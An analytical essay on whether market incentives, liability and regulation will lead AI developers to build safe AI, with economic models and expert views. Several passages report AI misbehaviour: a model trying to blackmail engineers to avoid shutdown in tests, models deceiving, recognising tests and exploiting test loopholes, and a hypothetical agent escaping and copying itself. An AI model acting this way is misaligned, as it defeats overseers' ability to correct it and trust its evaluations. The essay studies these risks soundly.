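# Will Economic Incentives Make AI Developers Build Safe AI, and Will Standards and Global Regulation Follow?

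## What is the claim, and who makes it?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of that effort falls to private companies. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models, and deployers build them into products or use them at work. People who study AI risk disagree about how these companies' pursuit of profit affects safety. Some of those who are calm about the risk argue that the profit motive will be the main reason companies make AI safe. If a system gets out of control, they say, its maker will lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its reputation, so it has good reason to prevent this. They expect the same interest to lead to industry standards and international rules.

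To "run amok" here means to act harmfully against the intentions of the developer or user. Spelled out, the argument makes four claims, each building on the one before:

1. Developers lose money when their AI runs amok, so they prevent it.
2. Developers come to share standards for preventing it.
3. Governments turn those standards into law and agree on them internationally.
4. All of this happens before any harm that nobody can reverse.

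Any of these can be true while the next is false. Even if every developer works hard to keep its systems under control, shared standards may not follow, because a company with a good method may prefer to keep it from rivals or may have legitimate reasons for secrecy. For example, Rohin Shah, who heads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that tests of whether a model can help build weapons of mass destruction produce information that outside evaluators may not be able to keep secure.

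Standards can also exist without law. Established developers might all follow the same practices while a newcomer legally ignores them, or one country might legislate while another doesn't. And good law can come late. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation among the industries in which companies raced to the bottom on safety, and they credit regulation with ending such races. Societies survived the accidents that happened before regulation. The fourth claim implies either that they can survive a similar delay with AI or that the rules will come sooner this time.

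The four claims are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If a reader gives each claim an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Sceptics of AI risk often use this kind of reasoning against their opponents. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long run of if-then steps and fail if any one step fails. The same objection applies to the reassuring story. Still, 41% would be the chance that events unfold as the story describes, not the chance that AI turns out safe. AI could turn out safe even if one of the claims failed, because the profit motive might be enough without the law, or a law might supply a motive that the market did not.

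### From a bad refund to a system nobody can stop

A very wide range of things counts as running amok, and the argument is much stronger at one end of that range than at the other.

An airline's chatbot might tell a passenger that she can claim a refund after her trip when the airline's rules don't allow it. When she complains, the airline pays her or loses her business, then presses the developer for a better model or switches to a competing developer. This is a very strong case for the profit motive because the fault is easy to see and trace, the victim is a paying customer, and the developer can improve the next version.

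Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in which strangers bear some of the harm. Someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot takes the order so literally that it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal. But the failure comes early and on a small scale, and they expect whoever runs the robot to shut it down at once and redesign it. More generally, they think an AI system will have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

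The same essay concedes that the argument weakens as the stakes rise. If one company's AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them, the company's later bankruptcy would be little comfort. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that is acting against their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an agent that escapes from a fairly obscure deployer and copies itself. A financial penalty comes after the harm, and in this case there might be nobody able to collect it and no chance to build a safer version.

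Failures along this range also differ in how easy they are to notice. A wrong refund is easy to spot, whereas a capable system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, recalls Anthropic's finding that its model Claude, in some test scenarios, tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid shutdown. An optimist can point out that the testing worked, because the developer caught the behaviour, while a pessimist will ask whether tests would catch a system that had learned to recognise them.

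So it matters which end of the range a piece of evidence comes from. For catastrophic misalignment, at the far end, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves look for protection mainly in better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure, not in market forces. They call this risk "speculative", by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether it is zero. Shah, who is fairly optimistic, told 80,000 Hours that success in steering today's models is not much evidence about superhuman ones, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose reasoning people cannot follow, have not yet arisen.

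### Four terms from economics

Most of the disagreement about incentives comes down to four ideas that economists and lawyers apply to ordinary products.

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the person responsible does not pay. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning earns money from its customers but does not compensate the neighbours it keeps awake. If an AI system harms people who are not its developer's customers and cannot make the developer pay, the developer's losses will be smaller than the harm, so it will have less reason to prevent the harm than if it bore all of it.

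Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about a product's safety than the buyer can find out. For example, someone selling a used car knows about problems with the brakes that the buyer cannot see. Buyers who cannot tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one cannot reward the safe one, even if they want to.

In a collective action problem, each party does best by holding back effort, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. For example, flatmates who share a kitchen all want it clean, but each would rather someone else cleaned it, so it stays dirty. AI developers may face this problem if caution takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Governments may face it too, if each fears that strict rules will send the industry abroad.

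Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It is a remedy for externalities because it shifts the cost of the harm back to whoever caused it. For example, a shopkeeper who has paid for the broken wrist of a customer who slipped will mop up spills faster afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the first two ideas to explain the old races to the bottom: companies could push the costs of poor safety on to others, and consumers and workers could not easily judge the danger. They say regulators can address these problems by inspecting and auditing how companies work, making them pay for what goes wrong, or requiring labels and certificates that give buyers the information sellers have.

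### The strong version and the weak version

The strong version of the claim is that market incentives are enough to make developers build safe AI. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go faster. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said that "the market will positively select for AIs that are more reliable", and would do so more efficiently than heavy-handed regulation. He expects the biggest companies to write such regulation for their own benefit. Asked whether independent auditors should have access to AI laboratories, he answered that auditing firms would appear on their own because customers would want proof of reliability.

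Even this version of the claim depends on courts and on liability rules that somebody has to write and enforce. Verdon starts from the premise that a deployer "is liable for or should be liable for" any harm its AI system causes. Deployers who expect to pay for the damage will then refuse to buy unreliable models, which pushes developers to make reliable ones. The difference between "is" and "should be" matters a lot. Yampolskiy observes that users of ordinary software must typically click "Agree" on terms that disclaim all responsibility on the maker's part. Where courts uphold such terms, or where the victim cannot show what went wrong, developers are under less pressure to make their models reliable.

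Narayanan and Kapoor hold the weak version, in which market forces will be enough in many cases and safety regulation should cover the rest. They expect companies to keep people in charge of AI systems mainly because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They also offer social media as a counterexample to any stronger version, writing that market forces there arguably failed to align revenue with the public good and that regulators were slow to act. Part of their explanation is that it is very hard to establish who is responsible for the harms people attribute to a news feed, whereas a crash can be traced to the plane's manufacturer.

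The strong version is false if there is a lasting gap between what is profitable and what is safe. The weak version assumes such gaps will occur, so it depends much more on the later claims about law and timing. Someone who retreats from the strong version to the weak one must now explain why governments will fill the gaps well, and soon enough.

### Who holds which position

Among the people who run AI companies, Daniela Amodei, the president and co-founder of Anthropic, has made the commercial case for safety most directly. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published in June, she said that business customers, who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, do not want models that make things up or produce harmful output. She said that "until pretty recently" safety and revenue were "100% in alignment". Now, she said, models improve so fast that the company needs time to understand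 the risks, and customers do not want to wait. Her example was Anthropic's decision to hold back a new class of model because of its potential for cyber warfare, even though customers were asking for access. She gave the company's mission as the reason for resisting them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, trusts engineers to make AI safe. In a public exchange on Twitter in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a way to make AI systems safe, in which case nobody would deploy them. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he has also said that AI can be safe by design, with a level of risk like that of aeroplanes. The comparison fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one, because aviation is on Narayanan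 and Kapoor's list of industries that once raced to the bottom.

Rohin Shah's optimism has less to do with sales. In a newsletter summary of an interview he gave in August 2019, he wrote that "we will see problems in advance, and we will solve them". His reason was that no developer has any use for an AI that works against its makers. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra effort from people who work on the long-term future. That figure depended on gradual progress. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with far less confidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025, he still expected developers to see many of the problems coming. But he had little faith in companies' public promises, which he said they can drop when they want to, and he preferred audits by outsiders. He therefore accepts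 much of the claim about incentives but doubts company promises, one of the usual routes to common standards.

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, is a more recent convert who until lately directed a British government-funded programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* reports that his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from around 70% to under 5%. He thinks that training models on written principles makes them good, that large-scale training on automatically checkable tasks makes them bad, and that market feedback will push developers towards training on principles. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that no plan works if it needs everyone simply to adopt the better technique. His reply disputes the second claim in the chain, and it would stand even if Davidad were right about the techniques.

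Critics attack different parts of the argument. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that industry will help bring about regulation. He points to tobacco and oil companies that denied the dangers of their products, and concludes that people whose income depends on unhindered AI development will resist limits on it. A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), disputes Shah's expectation that developers will learn from small failures before large ones occur. It argues that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, and compares waiting for failures to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

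A harsher objection applies whatever the companies' motives are. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintains that no team using anything like present methods could build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without catastrophe. If this is right, the first claim fails at "so they prevent it", because a company can want very badly to avoid a disaster and not know how.

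Yoshua Bengio used to be close to that position but has moved. Three years before his January 2026 interview with Goldman, he felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He now says he is very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. His view of incentives has not softened. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, rejected the idea that corporate self-regulation and existing laws are enough. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that stronger guardrails will probably cost more and that companies might not pay for them unless forced to (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI regulation*). He added that even companies with well-meaning leaders must match their rivals or disappear (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*), and he called for rules that bind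 all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation, but they expect it to fill gaps around a market that mostly works, whereas Bengio thinks government has to create the incentive in the first place.

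## Why would a profit-seeking company make its AI safe?

Companies in most industries spend money on making their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, applies economists' standard explanation for this to AI. It names market forces, liability law and regulation as the three sources of incentive.

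Market pressure to make products safe depends on what buyers know. Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is, and buyers can find out before they buy or from what happens to earlier buyers. Buyers who care about safety will refuse the dangerous product or pay less for it, and the company's reputation will suffer. In a well-functioning market where everyone had perfect information, companies would spend as much on safety as is best for society.

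Real markets fall short of this. Buyers often know less than the seller, the company may misjudge its own product, and bad managers may take foolish risks. Liability and regulation exist partly to correct these failures, and the threat of either can be enough to make a company more careful. A developer that expects a scandal to bring lawsuits and burdensome new rules has a reason to avoid one even before the rules exist. Askell and colleagues add that the company must look far enough ahead. For example, a start-up that will run out of money in six months has little reason to worry about a lawsuit in three years.

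Safety also costs money. The developer has to collect better data, run more tests and sometimes give up a lucrative product, and the delay may let a rival get to market first. Arriving later also has advantages, though. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, caution costs developers less than it seems to.

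The same three researchers thought that all these incentives looked weaker for AI than for other industries, partly because buyers can't inspect a complex AI system, just as passengers can't inspect the software that flies a plane. But they also argued that assuming companies care only about money is close to a worst case, because the people who run them, fund them and work for them also care about not hurting anyone. They thought such motives would rarely push against safety. That may be a little generous, since someone who believes their company must build powerful AI before a less careful rival does has an unselfish reason to hurry. Still, much of the appeal of an argument based on profit alone is that it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

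### Businesses pay for reliability

The optimists' most direct argument is that businesses want to buy safe AI. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of a million customers can't just ignore a wrong answer and try again, as an individual user might. Daniela Amodei said in the McDowell interview that safety and revenue overlap because businesses are rightly risk averse.

Evidence from some of her company's customers supports this. For *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) spoke to Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the business software company Salesforce. Johnston said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than competing models. The pressure passed from hospitals or banks to the deployer, and from the deployer to the developer, without a law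 requiring it.

Business buyers are also better placed than individuals to overcome the information problem, because they can hire specialists and test models themselves. For example, the drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated a range of AI models before it built a system on Claude to prepare the paperwork for clinical trials. Such a buyer doesn't have to understand how a neural network works to see which model makes fewer mistakes on its documents.

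Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that consumer businesses, by contrast, tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. On this view, the profit motive favours safety when the person paying is also the person who suffers if the product goes wrong, which is not the case for a free app funded by adverts. A reputation for caution may not help with the public either. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's warnings about AI might be part of the reason people distrust it, and cited a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good.

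Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operation in the Americas, told Kahn that business customers want to know whether the model rarely makes things up and whether it does what they asked. Those are real safety properties, and a model that lacked them would be dangerous in a hospital, but anyone would also want them in a good tool. Kahn thinks Claude wins business customers largely because it performs better at tasks they care about, above all writing code. Customers also watch the price, and Kahn thinks they may become less willing to pay extra as the differences between models shrink. So buyers punish faults they can see in their own work, but they have less reason to pay for protection against what a stranger might do with the same model.

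### Training that makes a model obedient also makes it useful

Optimists point out that safety and usefulness in language models have come largely from the same work. If they were separate features, a developer could cut spending on safety and put the money into usefulness.

A language model that has only been through the first stage of training predicts text. If asked a question, it may continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually have people compare two of its answers and pick the better one, then train the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, teaches the model to answer the question, and can also teach it not to insult the user or give dangerous advice. A developer with no interest in safety would still want most of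 this training, because almost nobody would pay for a model without it.

Dario Amodei described "synergies" of this kind to Kahn. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how to make a model follow human intentions and why it produces a particular output, and businesses cared about both. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written set of principles, which it calls constitutional AI, and Kahn attributes part of Claude's better performance on security to this training. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that training can stop people misusing a model, acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that such training has reduced harmful and biased outputs and has been "instrumental" in getting language models to market.

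But a developer sometimes has to choose between a more cautious product and a more useful one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model refusing every request to look for security flaws is no use to the people who defend computer systems. Researchers call this loss of usefulness the alignment tax.

A harder problem is that this kind of training rewards answers people approve of. People mostly approve of correct answers when they can check them, but when they can't, the training may teach the model to seem right. The commercial incentive has the same weakness. Customers can only pay for what appears to work, so a company could satisfy both them and its own trainers with a system that neither group understood.

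### Bad systems fail while the stakes are low

Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip errand illustrates a general pattern in which a system has to succeed at minor jobs before it gets important ones. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology" rather than a lucky accident. If they are right, a serious defect should usually show up long before anyone trusts the system with a power station.

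According to Kahn, Anthropic ran something close to this experiment when it worked with the testing company Andon Labs to see whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 could run the vending machines at its San Francisco headquarters. The model told employees to send payments to an account that didn't exist, stocked tungsten cubes, and offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic learned a good deal from the failure at very little cost, and nobody who had watched it would have trusted the same model to run payroll.

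Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. In most of these areas, organisations still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because it is hard to test a complicated model in every situation it might meet. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could improve them only by driving them in more realistic conditions, which they could safely do only in stages.

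But the essay also describes a faulty system that hospitals relied on for patient care before anyone noticed the problem. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been partly "predicting" what doctors already knew.

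Law is also a good part of the filter. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation often enforces the caution they describe, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices. The slow spread of AI in medicine is therefore weaker evidence for the strong version of the claim, that the market is enough, than for the weak version. Without the regulator, presumably only some hospitals would have been careful.

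The filter also assumes that behaviour in small jobs predicts behaviour in large ones, which may not hold for a system that recognises tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an important engineering problem and expect developers to have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. The argument depends heavily on whether detection keeps up with deception. If it does, the filter works for dangerous systems as well as clumsy ones; otherwise, it will remove the clumsy systems and promote the dangerous ones.

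Finally, some uses that matter early on involve no outside buyer. Kahn reported that by December 2025 Claude was drafting about 90% of Anthropic's own code, which human developers checked and edited. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, saw coding tools as a step towards models that write the code for later models. A developer that uses its model this way is its own customer. It has good reasons to want working code, but it is also the party most eager to move fast.

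### Alignment as the bottleneck

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, made a bolder argument in 2023. He argued that even people who mostly want to win the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, should be investing heavily in alignment. He thought a company might end up unable to deploy its most powerful system because it couldn't show the system was safe.

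His reasoning starts from how societies react to danger. In February 2020 hardly anyone in the United States was paying attention to covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He expected something similar with AI. As more powerful systems caused more frightening incidents, journalists, employees, boards of directors and governments would start asking questions. Nobody would let a company release a system that many experts gave a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The argument also applies to more ordinary risks, since a company could hardly deploy a system across the whole economy if it couldn't stop the system from breaking the law. In either case, a company with a convincing solution could go ahead, while rivals without one could not. A developer who could say only that its AI would probably not go haywire would not get permission.

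Aschenbrenner expected the public reaction to be clumsy, perhaps much too cautious, and thought this made a good solution more valuable. His argument would hold even if safety turned out to be the obstacle in only half of all possible futures, because solving it would still be worth an enormous amount of money.

This argument goes well beyond the one about business buyers, because most of the pressure comes from people who aren't customers. It therefore depends on the later steps in the argument, in which governments act in time. It also fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's belief that nobody was doing nearly enough to solve the problem. If the commercial reward was so large, companies should already have been pursuing it. Perhaps they hadn't seen it yet, or perhaps they had considered it and doubted that anyone would really stop them.

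One recent case partly fits his prediction. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back Mythos, the model his sister discussed at Stanford, for four months. Anthropic had a product it could sell and delayed the sale for safety reasons. However, neither an angry public nor a regulator forced the delay. The company was also worried about what people might do with Mythos, which is a different problem from an AI that acts against its developer's wishes.

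The bottleneck argument has two gaps even if the public does become worried. Public pressure would mostly affect releases, and a developer could build a dangerous system and use it only internally. People would also have to be able to tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. Aschenbrenner himself stressed that current methods rely on human supervision, and that people won't be able to supervise a system that produces 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. In that situation, the cheapest way to satisfy a worried public might be to produce reassuring test results.

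### How much safety would a company buy?

The arguments so far indicate which way incentives push but not how hard. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) tries to work out how strong they are. It describes a market with one developer, which Tsoy calls the provider, and several competing deployers. The deployers could be, for example, travel agencies that all use the same AI system to answer customers. Sometimes the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it.

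The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its system safe.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to do on its own data.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Everyone tries to maximize profit and anticipates what will happen at later steps. Only the deployers pay for accidents, but the developer still has a reason to make its system safe, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer one.

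Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of data used in safety training. If the total is n, the accident cost for each unit of a deployer's output is b/n^β, where b is the accident cost when n = 1 and β (beta) describes how quickly that cost falls as the data grows. If β = 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. If β is smaller, the same data helps less. The formula comes from research on how the errors of AI systems shrink with more training.

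Now take a single deployer and call its chosen total k. Two more symbols are needed. A is the amount of profit the deployer loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one, so its total loss from accidents is bA/k^β. And λ (lambda) is the price of one more piece of safety data, including the cost of training on it. The deployer wants to make the sum of its accident losses and its safety spending as small as possible:

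bA/k^β + λk

A little more safety data reduces the accident losses at a rate of βbA/k^(β+1) and costs λ. While the saving is larger than the cost, the deployer should buy more. It should stop when the two are equal:

βbA/k^(β+1) = λ

Rearranging gives the level it chooses:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, bA = 100 and λ = 1, k is the square root of 100, which is 10. The table compares that choice with some others, then shows what happens if a regulator's fines make every accident four times as expensive.

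| Safety level k | Accident losses | Safety spending | Total | Total if accidents cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 85 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | **20** | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 | **40** |
| 40 | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 50 |

At k = 10, the deployer could halve its accidents by moving to k = 20, but that would cost 10 more and save only 5. Making accidents four times as expensive moves the best choice to k = 20, which only halves accidents. The effect is smaller still where data helps less. If β = 0.25, quadrupling the penalty makes the deployer buy about three times as much data, but accidents fall by only about a quarter. In this model, fines reduce accidents, but a regulator who wants a large reduction has to make accidents very expensive.

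The level k is a total that includes what the developer has already done. Tsoy assumes that the developer's general safety data is less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own, so n pieces of it count as only n^ρ, where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. A deployer that wants a total of 10 adds 6 if the developer's work counts for 4, but only 3 if the developer does more and its work counts for 7. The total stays at 10 until the developer's contribution alone exceeds 10.

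### Competition, rules and who pays

For optimists, the most encouraging result in Tsoy's paper is that competition between deployers can increase safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies. Part of its gain is their loss, so agencies trying to maximise their joint profit would spend less on safety. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five deployers have moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, each chooses a safety level about 50% above the one that would be best for the industry as a whole.

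More competition doesn't always bring more safety. Adding competitors also reduces each one's profits, and a company that sells less has less to gain from lowering its costs. In Tsoy's model, the safety level each deployer aims for falls as the number of deployers rises. With enough deployers, the total can rise again, because the developer has so many customers that doing the safety work for all of them becomes worthwhile. Only one developer makes safety decisions in the model, so it can't show whether competition between developers weakens safety.

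The developer may invest too little. Its safety work saves money for every deployer, but it bargains with each one separately and gets only part of the savings back in fees. Suppose it gets half, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. It will collect only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the deployers still do some safety training themselves. The deployers would pay it to do more if they could act together. While the deployers are still training, this collective action problem makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce the total, because they make up the difference. Safety falls short only when the developer does all the work.

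Minimum standards can raise safety in the model, usually at some cost to profit. In the example above, a rule requiring every deployer to reach a safety level of 8 would change nothing, since they all choose 10 anyway. A rule requiring 15 would cut accidents by a third and raise each deployer's combined costs from 20 to about 21.7. A strict enough standard might lead deployers to stop using AI altogether. A moderate standard for the developer, by contrast, can increase the industry's total profit, because it forces the developer to do work that the deployers wanted but couldn't arrange to pay for. It leaves total safety unchanged unless it requires more than the deployers would have chosen themselves. Tsoy never finds that a standard reduces safety, but an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and one deployer, found that weak rules could reduce it.

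If a regulator shifts some existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees and the level of safety stays the same. This supports Guillaume Verdon's assumption that making deployers liable is enough to put pressure on developers, at least where the two can bargain freely. Adding new liability on top of what deployers already pay increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mostly shrinks the business, and spending on safety may shrink with it.

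All of these results depend on the simplifying assumptions that the deployers are identical, that none of them can use AI to drive the others out of the market, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. They also depend on each deployer knowing how much its accidents cost and how much additional data would help, information that Askell and colleagues feared would be missing.

Two omissions matter more for the wider argument. First, Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The accident formula describes common, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer as a company adds training data, and there is no reason to expect loss of control to follow the same curve. Second, the main measure of welfare, "market welfare", counts consumers' gains from buying the product and companies' earnings, but not the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy's finding that fierce competition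 can push safety above the level that maximises market welfare therefore doesn't show that society has too much safety. An appendix adds the missing harm, but the best level of safety doesn't always rise, because safer AI costs deployers less to use, so they sell more, which creates more opportunities for the accidents that training can't prevent.

The symbol b also has a narrow meaning, covering only what an accident costs the deployer through fines or a damaged reputation. If an accident hurts people who can't make the deployer pay, and nobody connects it with the company, b is zero and a profit-maximising company would spend nothing to prevent it.

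## Which dangers does a company have too little reason to prevent?

A company that wants to maximise profit will take a precaution if it saves the company more than it costs. Society gains more from the same precaution because everyone's losses count. These gains differ for four reasons, which can all apply to the same danger: some victims are outsiders, buyers can't judge how safe the product is, the damage may exceed everything the company owns, and some faults stay hidden while the product works well.

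### Harm to people outside the deal

Gabriel Weil is a law professor at Touro University who studies how tort law could apply to AI. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he pointed out that the price of an AI product leaves out the risk to outsiders. For example, a business might save money by choosing a cheap AI agent with weak safeguards, and a hospital might bear the cost when the agent damages the hospital's network.

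Customers who dislike this still have little reason to pay more, because one purchase barely changes the total risk. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, makes this point about pollution, then considers harder cases. A noisy bakery can reach a deal with its few neighbours, perhaps by giving them free bread. Smoke over a whole city affects too many people for that, but the city government can limit it. If the smoke drifts around the world, governments have to agree to limit it. If the damage comes decades later, politicians who face an election next year have little reason to act. They are even less likely to act if experts also disagree about whether the smoke is harmful. The essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI in this last group.

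Weil expects that victims of AI accidents will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system and the company behind it, whereas nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. When victims can do this, a court can make the company pay, and the externality shrinks or disappears.

### Safety that buyers cannot judge

Even when only the buyer is harmed, the market can fail to supply safety that the buyer would pay for. Suppose a careful developer spends $100 per customer on its model and a careless one spends $70. If buyers could tell the models apart, they would pay $120 for the careful developer's model and $80 for the careless one's, so the careful developer would earn a profit of $20 per customer and the careless one $10.

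Suppose buyers can't tell the careful model from the careless one and think any model they are offered is equally likely to be either. They will pay up to $100, the average of the two values. The careful developer then earns nothing, and the careless one earns $30. If the careful developer gives up or cuts its spending, buyers learn to expect carelessness and the price falls to $80. Nobody sells the careful model any more, even though buyers value it at $20 more than it costs to make.

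### Damages larger than the company

Even if the courts worked perfectly and held every company liable for all the harm it does, a company could lose no more than it has. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Lawyers call such a person or company judgment-proof.

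Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that much care, and L the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x)L

A company with assets of y, where y is less than L, can lose only y. If it cares only about its average profit, it minimises a different total:

x + p(x)y

In Shavell's model, a company takes less care the smaller its assets are compared with the harm it could cause, and a company with few enough assets takes no care at all.

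Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs an AI system that each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year. Society's expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $10 billion a year, so halving the chance would save $5 billion a year.

| Who bears the loss | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss per year | Saved by halving the risk | Gain after paying $1 billion |
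|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | **$4 billion** |
| Company worth $100 billion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | **−$0.95 billion** |
| Company worth $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion | **$0** |

The precaution would save society far more than it costs, but the company would spend $20 for every dollar it saved itself, so even a well-informed, honest company could refuse. In Tsoy's model, a regulator could always get more safety by making accidents more expensive, but here raising the fine has no further effect once it exceeds what the company owns.

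The last row of the table suggests that the problem is smaller for giant companies, a few of which are worth more than $2 trillion. But most of their value comes from profits that investors expect them to make in the future, and much of it could vanish on the day of the disaster, long before any victim collected damages.

Shavell also distinguishes how carefully to do something from whether to do it at all. If the system in the example earns its owner $2 billion a year, the company will keep running it, because its own expected loss is only $0.1 billion. It will do so even if the system's total benefit to everyone is less than society's expected loss of $10 billion. In Shavell's own example, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company has only $100 million to lose.

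How much care a company takes also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that a judgment-proof company often takes more care under the negligence rule, because reasonable care then removes its liability altogether, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If a court decided that halving the risk counted as reasonable care, the company in the example would save the whole $0.1 billion. That is still a tenth of the cost of halving the risk, so the company would have to be worth $1 trillion to break even.

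### Faults that ordinary use does not reveal

The company in the example knew its risk exactly, but real developers may not know theirs. Companies learn about their products' faults through complaints, refunds and lost sales. If a fault causes none of these before it causes a disaster, customers can't warn the company about it.

A developer can increase sales by making its model look safe, which doesn't always make it safe. This affects how it spends its safety budget. If it taught the model to stop insulting people, customers and journalists would notice within a week. If it investigated whether the model would behave differently when it believed nobody was watching, and found nothing, the model would look the same to customers as before.

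Tests before release are supposed to find dangers that customers can't. But *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The same report has some evidence for the optimists. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Ordinary customers would never have complained about that danger. Still, the developers were responding to a risk that their tests had alerted them to.

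### Obvious problems and hidden ones

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, separates "legible" safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, from "illegible" ones, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a widely shared blind spot. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a release until the legible problems are solved, but they may go ahead without noticing that an illegible problem remains.

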